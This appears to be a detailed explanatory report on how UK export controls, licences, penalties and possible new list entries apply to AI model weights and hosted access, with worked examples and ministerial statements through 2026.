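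If an employee later learns, rather than merely suspects, that the laboratory is developing a toxin weapon, the company must notify ECJU. It would also need a licence under Article 19 before answering the laboratory's technical questions, even if the laboratory had obtained the model from someone else.

### What if an army under embargo orders a vision model?

Suppose a company in Newcastle has a vision model that counts vehicles in car parks, and the Chinese army wants to buy it. The model is unlisted, so the end-use controls are the only issue as long as the company doesn't modify it. If the company retrains it on aerial photographs of tanks at the army's request, the new version is likely to be listed under ML21 as software "modified for military use".

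Installing the model in military drones is incorporation into a military item. If the company knows that the army will do this, Article 4(4) of the Regulation requires it to tell ECJU, which will advise whether it needs a licence. This applies even if the model is an off-the-shelf product, because Article 4 has no equivalent of the retail exception in Article 12A.

If the army wants the model to count parked cars at its headquarters, Article 4(2) does not apply, but Article 12A could. The company would then need a licence only after receiving a notice, and ECJU might not send one, since this use is unlikely to have a "relevant consequence". But if a police force wanted the same model to track the cars of political opponents, ECJU would have to consider internal repression.

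The company might instead offer the army hosted access. Article 12A covers only exports of goods and electronic transfers, and a model's output, such as the number of cars in a photograph, would hardly count as technology. The Order's control on technical assistance doesn't apply either, because it is limited to WMD. Under ECJU's approach to hosted software, an embargoed army could therefore use an unlisted model through a website without an export licence, unless sanctions prevented it. If that approach is right, this is a substantial gap in the military controls, since the army would get much the same benefit as from having the weights.

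### What can the provider of an open download know?

A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download usually knows very little about who downloads them. It may see an IP address, which suggests a country but can be misleading, and perhaps a username. It sees neither when people download copies from other websites.

The legislation doesn't fully support ECJU's WMD guidance, which excludes all public-domain software and technology from the WMD controls. The public-domain exemption does not extend to Article 6, and Article 4 of the Regulation has none of its own.

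The possibility that someone will misuse a capable biology model is probably not enough for Article 6 to apply to its release. If a million people download the model, it is quite possible that at least one has bad intentions. But the article refers to what the software is or may be "intended" for, which suggests that it requires evidence about the plans of some person or group. If the possibility of misuse were enough, the article would also restrict chemistry software and much else that people download every day. A developer's own safety tests do not change this by themselves, because they show what the model can do, not what any user intends to do with it.

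If someone at a foreign laboratory writes to ask how to adapt the model for a weapon, the developer now has specific knowledge of that intended use. The developer must not help and should report the request to ECJU. It should also refuse to send the file directly, even though it may be unable to stop the person from downloading it.

Asking users for their employer and purpose would make a developer more likely to spot such people. The answers could also give the developer grounds for suspicion, and if the developer then chose whom to approve, the weights would no longer be in the public domain. A developer that asks these questions therefore needs someone to read the answers before it releases the file.

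## How is a transfer licensed, and what follows if it is not?

A developer that shares controlled weights with engineers abroad cannot apply for a licence every time one of them opens a file. The UK has three main kinds of export licence, which the UK government's annual report for 2025 describes as follows:

| Licence | What it permits | How a company gets it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
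| Open general | Listed items to listed destinations, for any exporter that meets the conditions | Registers online | Generally until the government revokes it |
| Open individual | Repeated transfers of specified items to specified destinations, and sometimes to specified recipients | Applies to ECJU | Generally five years |
| Standard individual | Specified items to a specified recipient, up to a set quantity | Applies to ECJU | Generally two years, or one for a temporary export |

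A standard individual licence suits a single delivery, such as the Bristol company's transfer of its sonar model to the partner in Ohio, but it works poorly for a shared repository. A limit on quantity means little for a file that people can open any number of times, and a new partner usually requires a new application. In 2025, applications on ECJU's newer computer system took a median of 19 working days, and ECJU finished 53% of them within 20 days, against a target of 70%.

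For daily access, a company should first look for an open general licence that fits. If none does, it can apply for an open individual licence, which covers many transfers without a new application for each. ECJU issued 247 of these in 2025 and rejected 44 applications, usually because it wanted to look at the recipients more closely. A rejected company can still apply for standard individual licences. An open individual licence covers only the items it specifies, so a company that retrains its model to do something new should check that the new version still fits the description.

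### What does the June 2026 licence cover?

The UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026) came into force on 25 June. It covers exports of most Annex I items to the EU states, Australia, Canada, Chile, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United States and Uruguay, as well as the Crown Dependencies and most British Overseas Territories. It combines two older licences and adds some destinations. ECJU expects it to save exporters more than 500 applications a year, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK’s new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*.

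The licence provides for exports from Northern Ireland, so a Belfast company could use it to send Annex I weights to Boston, although the firm also writes that the licence covers exports from Great Britain only.

Four limits matter to an AI developer:

- The licence does not cover the military list or Schedule 3.
- It excludes every entry in Annex IIg of the Regulation (in Northern Ireland, the equivalent list in the EU regulation).
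- It does not apply where the WMD or military end-use controls require a licence.
- For Chile, Singapore, South Korea, Uruguay and the listed territories and dependencies, it excludes some further entries, including 4D004 and the part of 4E001 on developing intrusion software.

The London security company whose model falls under 4D004 could therefore use the licence for its engineer in California, but not if the engineer moved to Singapore. India and Brazil are not on the list at all.

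One condition requires exporters to enter their licence reference on the customs declarations system, except when they send "technology" by telephone, fax or other electronic media. The exception doesn't mention software, so a literal reading requires a company that emails a program to put the reference on a customs declaration, even though emails don't go through customs. The omission is probably a drafting slip, but a company that classifies its weights as software could ask ECJU to confirm this.

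Other open general licences also cover intangible items. The UK government's *Open general export licence technology for dual-use items* (2013), last updated in December 2025, covers electronic transmission. Separate licences cover military technology, and military software and source code. Each licence has its own destinations and exclusions.

### Can a military developer use the AUKUS licence?

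AUKUS is a defence partnership between Australia, the UK and the United States. Its open general licence covers both Annex I and the military list, but only for exports among the three countries and between members of an "Authorised User Community". A UK company applies to the Ministry of Defence to join and must keep evidence that each recipient was a member at the time of the transfer.

The Export Control Joint Unit replaced the licence on 8 April 2026. According to its *NTE 2026/10* (2026), the new version also permits exports to the three countries' armed forces, including when they are deployed elsewhere. The notice lists no other change, so the exclusions in the previous version, the UK government's *Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations)* (2025), probably still apply. An exporter should check them against the current text.

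The list of exclusions is long, and it probably rules out the Bristol company's model. It includes sonar arrays that detect and identify submarines in real time and operate below 20 kHz, where much of a submarine's noise lies. It also includes the software and technology for such arrays. Even if the partner in Ohio belongs to the community, the Bristol company would need another licence. A model that predicts engine faults in ordinary army lorries would be much more likely to qualify.

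The table shows how both licences apply to entries an AI developer might encounter, assuming that Annex IIg does not exclude the entry and that the AUKUS exclusions have not changed.

| Entry | June 2026 dual-use licence | AUKUS licence |
|---|---|---|
| 4D004, software for generating or controlling intrusion software | Yes, but not to the newer destinations | Yes |
| 3D507 and 3E505, software and technology connected with advanced chips | Yes | Yes |
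| ML21 and ML22, military software and technology | No | Yes, with many exclusions |
| PL8001, technology for explosives detectors | No | No |

The June licence can cover the chip entries only because they moved to Annex I in December 2025. It is less clear whether the licence covers code-breaking software under 5D002, because it excludes code-breaking equipment for the newer destinations but does not mention the matching software. A company with a code-breaking model should read Annex IIg closely before relying on that omission.

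### How does ECJU classify a model and decide an application?

Exporters have to classify their own items. ECJU's classification service normally gives a view, but it has been paused since October 2026, so the surest way to get an official answer is to apply for a licence. The application must include technical specifications, which ECJU's specialists check against the control list. In 2025 ECJU told 2,865 applicants for standard individual licences that they did not need one, about 19% of its outcomes for that licence type. For a model, the specifications should probably cover its purpose, its training data and any fine-tuning, since those facts determine whether most of the relevant entries apply.

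If the item needs a licence, officials assess the application against the eight Strategic Export Licensing Criteria:

1. The UK's international obligations, including sanctions and arms embargoes.
2. Human rights and humanitarian law in the destination.
3. Peace and security inside the destination.
4. Peace and security more widely.
5. The national security of the UK and its allies.
6. The buyer country's conduct, including its attitude to terrorism.
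7. The risk of diversion to an undesirable user or use.
8. Whether the destination can afford the purchase without serious harm to its economy.

The criteria differ in how much discretion they leave the government. Under the second criterion, it will not grant a licence if there is a clear risk that someone might use the item for internal repression. A vision model for a police force that tracks political opponents would probably fail that test. The fifth criterion only requires the government to take security risks into account.

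Diversion is by far the most common ground for refusal. The government refused 508 standard individual licences of all kinds in 2025 and cited the seventh criterion, on diversion, 437 times, sometimes alongside others. That criterion includes "reverse engineering or unintended technology transfer", a serious concern with weights because a recipient can copy them perfectly and retrain them. An applicant might address that concern by offering hosted access or by keeping the file on a machine the customer cannot open. Appeals rarely succeed; ECJU upheld the refusal in 87 of the 91 it finalised in 2025.

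Even if a deal has an export licence, ministers can review and block it under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 if it gives someone control over a sensitive asset. Assets include intellectual property such as source code and algorithms. Licensing an AI model to a foreign company can count, because the test is whether the buyer gains the right to use the asset. In July 2022, in the first prohibition under the Act, the Business Secretary stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The parties to an asset deal do not have to notify the government in advance, but if they do, they can find out whether it objects before they hand anything over.

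### What must a company record?

Article 29 of *The Export Control Order 2008* requires anyone using an open general licence to keep records from which an inspector can identify each act done under it. For an electronic transfer, the records must describe the act and the software or technology. They must also give the date or range of dates, the names and addresses of the exporter and the recipient, the end-user's name and address if the exporter knows them, and any further information the licence requires.

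The article does not expressly require a record of the control-list entry or the recipient's location at the time of the transfer, but a company needs both to show that the licence covered the transfer. The recipient's address does not establish their location, since they may be travelling. A useful record for the security company might give the version of the weights, the control-list code 4D004, the engineer's name and address, the city where the engineer was working and the dates of access.

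Ordinary business systems rarely produce such a record. Squire Patton Boggs' *Airbus Operations Limited* points out that records made at despatch miss a transfer that happens when an engineer grants access to a repository. It recommends logs at the point of access, which for AI means the repository and the storage that holds the weights.

Article 29 requires records to be kept for at least three years from the end of the calendar year, or longer if the licence says so. The June 2026 licence gives four years in an explanatory note. The note is formally not part of the licence, but it would be unwise to keep records for only three years on that basis. Companies with individual licences must follow the conditions of those licences, and Article 20 of the Regulation separately requires dual-use exporters to keep records.

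ECJU inspects companies that hold open licences, and those with standard individual licences that involve electronic transfers. It made 383 checks in 2025, 41% more than in 2024. That year it also sent 66 warning letters and suspended licences twice. Almost a quarter of the companies it checked for the first time were rated non-compliant, the worst of its four grades.

### Which breaches are offences, and what are the penalties?

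A company can commit an offence by sending a controlled file without a licence even if nobody there knew the file was controlled. Article 35 of *The Export Control Order 2008* covers the offences for dual-use items, and Article 34 covers parallel offences for the Order's own controls, including the military list. The most serious penalties are for people who set out to evade the rules.

| Breach | What the prosecution has to prove about the person's state of mind | Maximum penalty |
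|---|---|---|
| Emailing listed dual-use weights without a licence | Nothing | Fine of £2,500 |
| Failing to tell the government about a known WMD or military end-use | Awareness of the end-use | Two years in prison |
| Sending an item without a licence after the government has warned of a WMD use | No intent to evade | Two years in prison |
| Breaking a licence condition or the Article 29 record-keeping rules | No intent to evade | Two years in prison |
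| Knowingly taking part in a prohibited export or transfer to evade the controls | Knowledge and intent to evade | Ten years in prison |

The first figure was £1,000 until 20 May 2025. *NTE 2025/13* says that the maximum for "certain offences" rose from level 3 to level 4 on the standard scale of fines. It does not list the offences, but simple breaches under Article 35 carried a level 3 fine, so the increase almost certainly applies to them.

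An unlicensed export is punishable by up to ten years in prison only where there is intent to evade the controls. Lawyers sometimes describe that maximum as applying to any unlicensed export, as Squire Patton Boggs do in their article on the June licence. The lower penalties are uneven. A company that emails its weights without realising they are listed risks a small fine, while one that obtains the right licence but keeps poor records commits an offence that can carry a prison sentence.

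Posting the same weights on a memory stick can also bring a larger penalty than emailing them, because physical exports come under the Customs and Excise Management Act 1979 instead of these two articles. In 2024 a court imposed an £80,000 penalty on EDM Limited under that Act for exporting military training equipment to Qatar without a licence. The provision it used does not require deliberate evasion.

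### What happens if a company reports itself?

Most cases do not reach court. The UK government recorded no convictions for export control offences in 2025, although four cases were awaiting trial. In the same year, HMRC received 267 voluntary disclosures, in which companies report their own breaches. It sent 212 warning letters in response to disclosures and took no further action in 95 cases.

For more serious breaches, HMRC may offer a compound settlement, a payment that the company makes instead of facing prosecution. To qualify under HMRC's *Agreed compound settlements for strategic export and sanction offences* (2026), the breach must have been inadvertent or the result of weak internal controls, and the company must have reported it to HMRC voluntarily. If the company refuses the offer, HMRC will refer the case to prosecutors.

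A developer that finds controlled weights in a folder open to staff abroad therefore has a good reason to report it quickly. It should close the access, preserve the logs and work out who opened the files and where. Disclosure can now lead to publicity, however, because HMRC has begun naming some of the companies that settle. The first was Petrofac Facilities Management, which paid £569,157 in June 2026 for breaches of the Russia sanctions rather than the export control list.

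The most important case for software companies is that of Airbus Operations, which paid more than £6.4 million in July 2026 in HMRC's largest settlement for strategic export offences. Airbus had repeatedly failed to keep accurate records of transfers of controlled technology under three open general licences, and had once broken a condition of an individual licence. HMRC has not said that any technology reached the wrong person. Nor has it said how many transfers there were, what the technology was or how it calculated the sum, so other companies can infer little about what a similar failure would cost them. But the case does show that HMRC will pursue poor records of intangible transfers even without alleging an unlicensed export.

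### Has there been a case about AI?

Neither the annual report for 2025 nor the settlements HMRC had published by September 2026 describe a case about AI. The Airbus settlement is the only one that expressly concerns transfers of technology, and HMRC does not say whether those transfers were electronic.

The four settlements in 2025 came to about £4.29 million. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/08* (2025) reports two of them, for £3,231,762 and £431,232, and the UK government's *NTE 2025/31* (2025) reports another for £620,515. All three were for unlicensed exports of military goods. The fourth settlement was for £10,900.

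This is weak evidence that AI companies are complying. The annual report gives only the number of warning letters, so a breach involving model weights could have ended in one without becoming public. It is also possible that few models have needed a licence so far.

A third explanation is that electronic transfers are hard to detect. Officers made 172 seizures of strategic goods in 2025, and stopped unlisted items from leaving the UK in another 77 cases because of their suspected end-use. Both kinds of action depend on a physical object reaching customs. Weights sent from a server in London to a laptop in Seoul do not pass through customs, and the June 2026 licence does not require a customs entry for technology sent electronically. To a network operator, an encrypted 140-gigabyte model looks much like any other large file. If the recipient opens the model remotely, the only record may be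 in the developer's logs, which the developer may delete after a few weeks.

ECJU's inspections are less help in finding unlicensed transfers than their number suggests, because they target companies that already have licences. A start-up that has never realised its model is on the control list won't have a licence, so it is unlikely to be inspected. Unless someone reports an unlicensed transfer or investigators find it while looking into something else, the government will usually learn of it only if the start-up discovers its mistake and discloses it.

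## What have UK regulators and ministers said about AI, and should the list name it?

Officials have said little in public about how export controls apply to AI. ECJU has published no guidance specifically on models, weights or training data, and ministers have mostly answered questions about AI by describing the export control system in general terms. Exporters have to rely on the general guidance on technology and on advice about individual cases.

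### Has ECJU issued anything on AI?

No notice to exporters published up to the start of December 2026 has a title about AI models or data. The latest, notice 2026/25 of 1 December, ends the issuing of new open individual licences for cryptographic items, according to Military Technologies' *UK stops issuing cryptographic open export licences* (2026). A developer with a code-breaking model would now apply for a military or dual-use open licence instead.

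Developers can still ask ECJU questions. Its helpline received more than 2,600 calls and 27,500 emails in 2025, according to the UK government's annual report for that year. The End-User Advisory Service dealt with 9,827 enquiries and sent 1,085 letters raising WMD or military concerns. But that service assesses the customer rather than the model, and the classification service is paused.

Advice on individual cases also goes only to the company that asked. If ECJU told one developer that its weights were technology and another that similar weights were software, neither would know that the other had received different advice. ECJU planned to finish reviewing its published guidance during 2026, which would be a good opportunity to add a case study about an AI model.

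### Do regulators treat weights as technology?

Azman claims that regulators treat weights as embodying technical knowledge, but the article cites no official source, and ECJU's guidance and notices contain no such statement. If this were established practice, it would largely settle whether weights are technology. Azman also claims that ECJU treats code, models and data as "potentially" licensable, which is less likely to be wrong but much less informative.

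The article describes only hypothetical ECJU interventions. The University of Manchester case is real, but it arose under the National Security and Investment Act, so it is not evidence of how ECJU classifies models.

The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025) contains one small piece of official evidence that an AI product can be controlled. Its list of controlled equipment that the government had approved as gifts to other countries includes "dual-use Analytics Software (AI software)", worth £45,000, for Moldova's defence ministry. The list does not give a control entry for the software, so officials may have considered it controlled because of its encryption, for example, and not because of anything its model could do. They also called the whole product software, which does not show how they would classify a file of weights on its own.

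### What happened to the review promised in 2024?

In 2023 the government committed to consulting on how export controls should deal with sensitive emerging technologies. In March 2024 an MP asked how effective the controls were for AI, quantum technology, biometric tools and intangible transfers. Alan Mak, then a business minister, replied on 17 April 2024 in a written answer headed *Export controls* that the government would "shortly" publish the results of a review and launch a public consultation.

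The next day, the Cabinet Office repeated the promise of a consultation in a written statement, *Economic Security* (UK Parliament, 2024). When an MP asked what the National Cyber Security Centre did about the same four subjects, the Department for Business and Trade described the centre's general role in licensing and did not mention AI.

The 2024 general election then interrupted the review. Government officials reported that they could not finish it or discuss its findings with businesses, and left the next steps to ministers. ECJU later merged it with a review of the military end-use controls, because those controls were an important way to deal with unlisted emerging technologies. The combined review finished in the summer of 2025.

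The UK government's 2025 report gives only some of the conclusions. The National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, agreed that the system was "agile and effective" at managing the risks from emerging technologies. It also agreed that departments should work together more closely, the UK should coordinate more with its partners, and exporters affected by the military end-use controls needed more guidance. ECJU began holding sessions with businesses and research organisations, but the report does not mention the public consultation ministers had promised.

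That conclusion is hard to assess without the evidence behind it. "Effective" could mean that ECJU prevents dangerous transfers, or only that ministers have enough power to stop one they know about. For AI, the second meaning is easier to believe, because electronic transfers are hard to detect. SIPRI points out that authorities may need specialised audits using digital forensics to prove a breach. The published summary also does not show whether the reviewers considered weights.

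### Could ministers stop the release of a dangerous model?

In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the public release of a model if the AI Security Institute found that it posed a serious risk of helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI should be regulated "at the point of use". He gave two examples of existing powers: procurement law, which can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector, and legislation on chemical and biological incidents. Neither is a general power to stop a developer from publishing weights.

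Narayan did not mention export controls, although the WMD control in Article 4(1) of the Regulation might sometimes apply. For example, if a developer in Leeds were about to publish its model's weights, and officials had evidence that a foreign group planned to use them to make a nerve agent, a notice requiring a licence might prevent the upload.

A worrying test result would probably not be enough by itself, since Article 4 depends on someone's intended use. A notice to a British exporter would also have no effect on an American company publishing weights from its own servers. The omission may just be because Narayan's department did not run export controls, so it should not be taken as a legal opinion that they could never apply.

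### What did ministers tell MPs in July 2026?

The Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, led to plans for a review of export licensing. An MP asked whether the licensing review would cover sensitive technologies and intangible transfers. Douglas Alexander (2025), in *Arms Trade*, replied that it would consider how licensing could support British companies in international defence programmes, and that there were no plans to change how ECJU operated or the criteria it applied. He did not say whether the review would look at particular technologies.

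A year later the government was still drafting the terms of reference. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, explained the delay on 15 July 2026 at a hearing of the Business and Trade Sub-Committee on Economic Security, Arms and Export Controls (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He described an internal review of processes, data and transparency, with no timetable. Liam Byrne, who chaired the hearing, asked whether the review should also consider how to prevent the spread of AI and quantum technology with military uses.

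Coaker replied that this was "a discussion to be had". He then mentioned "the use of AI" alongside the collection and sharing of data, which sounds more like officials using AI in their own work than companies exporting it. The minister did promise to show the committee the draft terms of reference, so MPs will have a chance to ask for AI exports to be included.

Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, was more openly worried. He listed AI among the technologies behind "some of the most frightening risks" and asked for the committee's views on them. He added that export controls often deal with physical goods when the concern is knowledge in people's heads. Controlling that knowledge could require a much larger change than adding AI to the list, because the ordinary controls do not cover what a British engineer explains from memory at a meeting in Warsaw.

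Doughty did not propose any such change, and the hearing took place a week before a new prime minister was due to take office. These remarks show that ministers recognised the problem, but they are weak evidence of what the government will do next.

### What would clearer controls look like?

SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann makes several proposals to governments in general, as part of a project led by the campaign group Privacy International. The easiest for the UK to adopt would be guidance on when algorithms, training data and models count as "required" technology or "specially designed or modified" software. ECJU could publish this without a change in the law. Worked examples would help most with difficult cases, such as a general model that a company has fine-tuned for a navy, or a labelled dataset separated from the model it was used to train.

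Guidance would also make the existing rules easier to enforce. Brockmann notes that some companies and researchers do not realise they are exporters. A start-up that had read an official example about model weights would find it harder to claim that it thought export controls covered only machinery.

Another proposal, which would go further than guidance, is for states to identify the uses of AI that should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. Software specially designed for such a weapon is already on the military list, but an unlisted vision model sold to the Brazilian army normally needs no licence, even if the army plans to install it in one. Controlling that end use could close the gap. This would work only if exporters knew what their customers were planning, and governments would have to agree how much human supervision a weapon could have and still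 count as "fully autonomous".

Brockmann also suggests extending military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users. The UK has already done part of this through Article 12A, but only for users connected with embargoed countries. An extension could cover a police force in a country that isn't embargoed that wanted a model to identify protesters.

The proposal closest to naming AI on the list is Brockmann's, which would add entries for particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition. He would also add technical parameters to the related software and technology controls, so that exporters could classify their models and training data more easily. Ideally, the entries would come from the Wassenaar Arrangement or the EU, so that companies in several countries followed the same rules.

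Treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons give governments a clear basis for refusing exports that would help to build them. Brockmann argues that there is no similar agreement on which military uses of AI are too dangerous to support. A list entry can require a company to apply for a licence, but officials would still have to decide which applications to refuse.

### What are the arguments against naming AI?

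A parliamentary committee asked the government whether the UK had its own way of controlling exports of new technologies such as AI. Elizabeth Truss (2021), then the trade secretary, replied that the UK could add items to its list unilaterally but preferred to work through the international regimes. Before acting alone, ministers would consider whether a control could prevent foreign buyers from getting the item, since they might easily find it elsewhere, and whether it was fair to British exporters whose foreign competitors did not face the same control.

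That argument is strong for many general models, because a licence requirement for a British language model achieves little if the buyer can download a comparable one openly published in another country. It is much weaker for the Bristol company's sonar classifier or the Glasgow laboratory's virus model, which may have no close substitute. But the existing entries probably cover those models anyway.

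A general AI entry would therefore have the most effect where civilian uses are widest, and would cause the disruption that SIPRI itself warns about. A British company might need permission to send the same model to a hospital, a bank and a games studio, and ECJU would have to process the applications.

Setting a threshold is also hard. The drone entry can refer to flight time because anyone can measure it, but a model's performance depends on the test. A facial recognition system might identify 99% of people from passport photographs and far fewer from blurred street video. An entry based on performance would have to specify the test images, the size of the database and the acceptable number of false matches. Developers could also improve their products faster than officials could revise the test.

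The effect on research would depend on how ministers drafted the entry. University laboratories rarely train the largest models, so an entry limited to those models would have little direct effect on universities. An entry for models that design viruses could immediately affect a small biology group, for example if it wanted to share unpublished weights with a laboratory in Canada.

Guidance is easier to justify than a general entry for AI. It would help companies apply existing rules, and ECJU could quickly correct any misleading examples. A narrow entry could still be justified for a specific use that the current list misses. Facial recognition is a better candidate than language models, because an entry could describe its function without covering most of the AI industry.

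### What did the American rule on weights do?

The United States tried a general entry in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), the rule set controls on advanced chips and certain model weights by sorting countries into three tiers. Exports to the first two tiers would either be exempt or carry a presumption that the government would grant a licence. The rule was meant to spread American AI to trusted users while keeping it from strategic competitors.

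The rule covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common way to estimate this figure counts six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For example, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold. A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can make this calculation before training begins, without testing the finished model for dangerous abilities.

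However, the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. A small model trained on laboratory data about one virus could be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on novels and web pages. Better training methods also allow developers to reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable models unless officials kept lowering it.

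The rule exempted published weights, so a developer could put a model on a public website without a licence but might need one to send an unpublished model to a single customer. The exemption protected open research and reflected the fact that a licence requirement cannot recall a file that anyone can already download. But it also meant the rule did not restrict public release, which spreads a model most widely.

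Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to comply with the rest, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Shortly before the May deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and Mayer Brown was still describing that policy in June 2026. The weights control was therefore never properly tested, and there is no useful record of how many licences it would have required or whether it would have kept any model from a competitor.

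### What would a British entry need?

Ministers already have the power to add an AI entry to the list, because the Export Control Act 2002 lets them control technology based on how it could be used, as Azman notes. To stay within the Act's limits, they would probably need evidence of a threat to national security and a good reason for any interference with research and publication.

Ministers can amend the list quickly. The latest amendments were due to take effect only four weeks after ministers laid them before Parliament. The UK Government (2024) acknowledged in its explanatory memorandum to the April 2024 regulations on emerging technologies that it had held no formal consultation, and pointed out that the changes followed international arrangements. Skipping consultation would be harder to justify for an entry on model weights that the UK had devised alone.

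An entry can apply to only some destinations. In 2019 ministers controlled exports of submersible vessels and related software and technology to Russia, which Truss gave as an example of the UK acting alone. They could limit an entry for weights to a few destinations. This would leave most trade unaffected but make it more important to check whether a buyer planned to pass the weights on.

The entry should expressly cover weights, whether they count as software or technology. If it used a computing threshold, it would also need a rule for fine-tuned versions. Training a small adapter may take less than a thousandth of the computing used to train the original model, so a threshold that counted only the adapter's training would miss it. The drafters would have to decide whether to count the original training as well.

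Ministers would also have to deal with hosted access, because a control on weights alone would probably not affect customers who use a model through a website. To stop foreign users from getting a model's help with cyberattacks, they would need different wording and possibly a different definition of transfer.

The choice between Schedule 3 and the British version of Annex I would also have consequences that have nothing to do with AI:

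| Question | Entry in Schedule 3 | Entry in British Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Where in the UK does it apply? | Everywhere | Great Britain only |
| Which destinations does it cover? | Those the entry specifies | Every country outside the UK |
| Are published weights exempt? | Only if they count as technology | Yes, in categories 1 to 9 |
| Does it cover making weights available, as well as sending them? | Not expressly | Yes |
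| Does the June 2026 dual-use licence cover it? | No | Yes, for listed destinations, unless the licence excludes it |

If ministers chose Schedule 3 and wanted an exemption like the American one, they would have to write it into the entry. Moving an entry to another list later also creates work. When the 2024 controls moved to Annex I, ECJU had to update six open general licences, according to Strong & Herd's *Notice to Exporters 2025/33*.

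### Should the UK wait for other countries?

An international entry would address Truss's concern about foreign competitors, but it could take a long time because the Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member. Members still agreed on 40 recommendations for changes to the lists in December 2025, according to the UK government, at a meeting where British officials criticised Russia's war in Ukraine. Technical revisions to existing entries are probably easier to agree on than a new control on AI models, which could affect every member's military plans.

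The UK could seek controls on models that help design dangerous viruses through the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. The group discussed emerging technologies in 2025, and Russia is not a member. The UK could also act with a smaller group of allies, as it did in 2024.

The EU's position matters most for Northern Ireland, where the EU's Annex I applies. In September 2026, the European Commission announced an update to that list covering chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing circuits, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Some additions went beyond what the international groups had decided, to reflect further commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar.

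If ministers added weights only to the British Annex I, a company in Bristol would need a licence to send a covered model to Boston, but a company in Belfast would not. The Bristol company could send the file to a Belfast office, which could pass it on. Officials might be able to treat the two steps as one export from Great Britain, but they would have to show that the company had planned both from the start.

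An entry in Schedule 3 would avoid this problem because the Order applies throughout the UK. Ministers could leave EU countries off the list of destinations, so a Belfast company could still send its weights to Dublin without a licence. Once the EU adopted a matching entry, ministers could move the control to Annex I, as they did with the emerging-technology controls in 2025.
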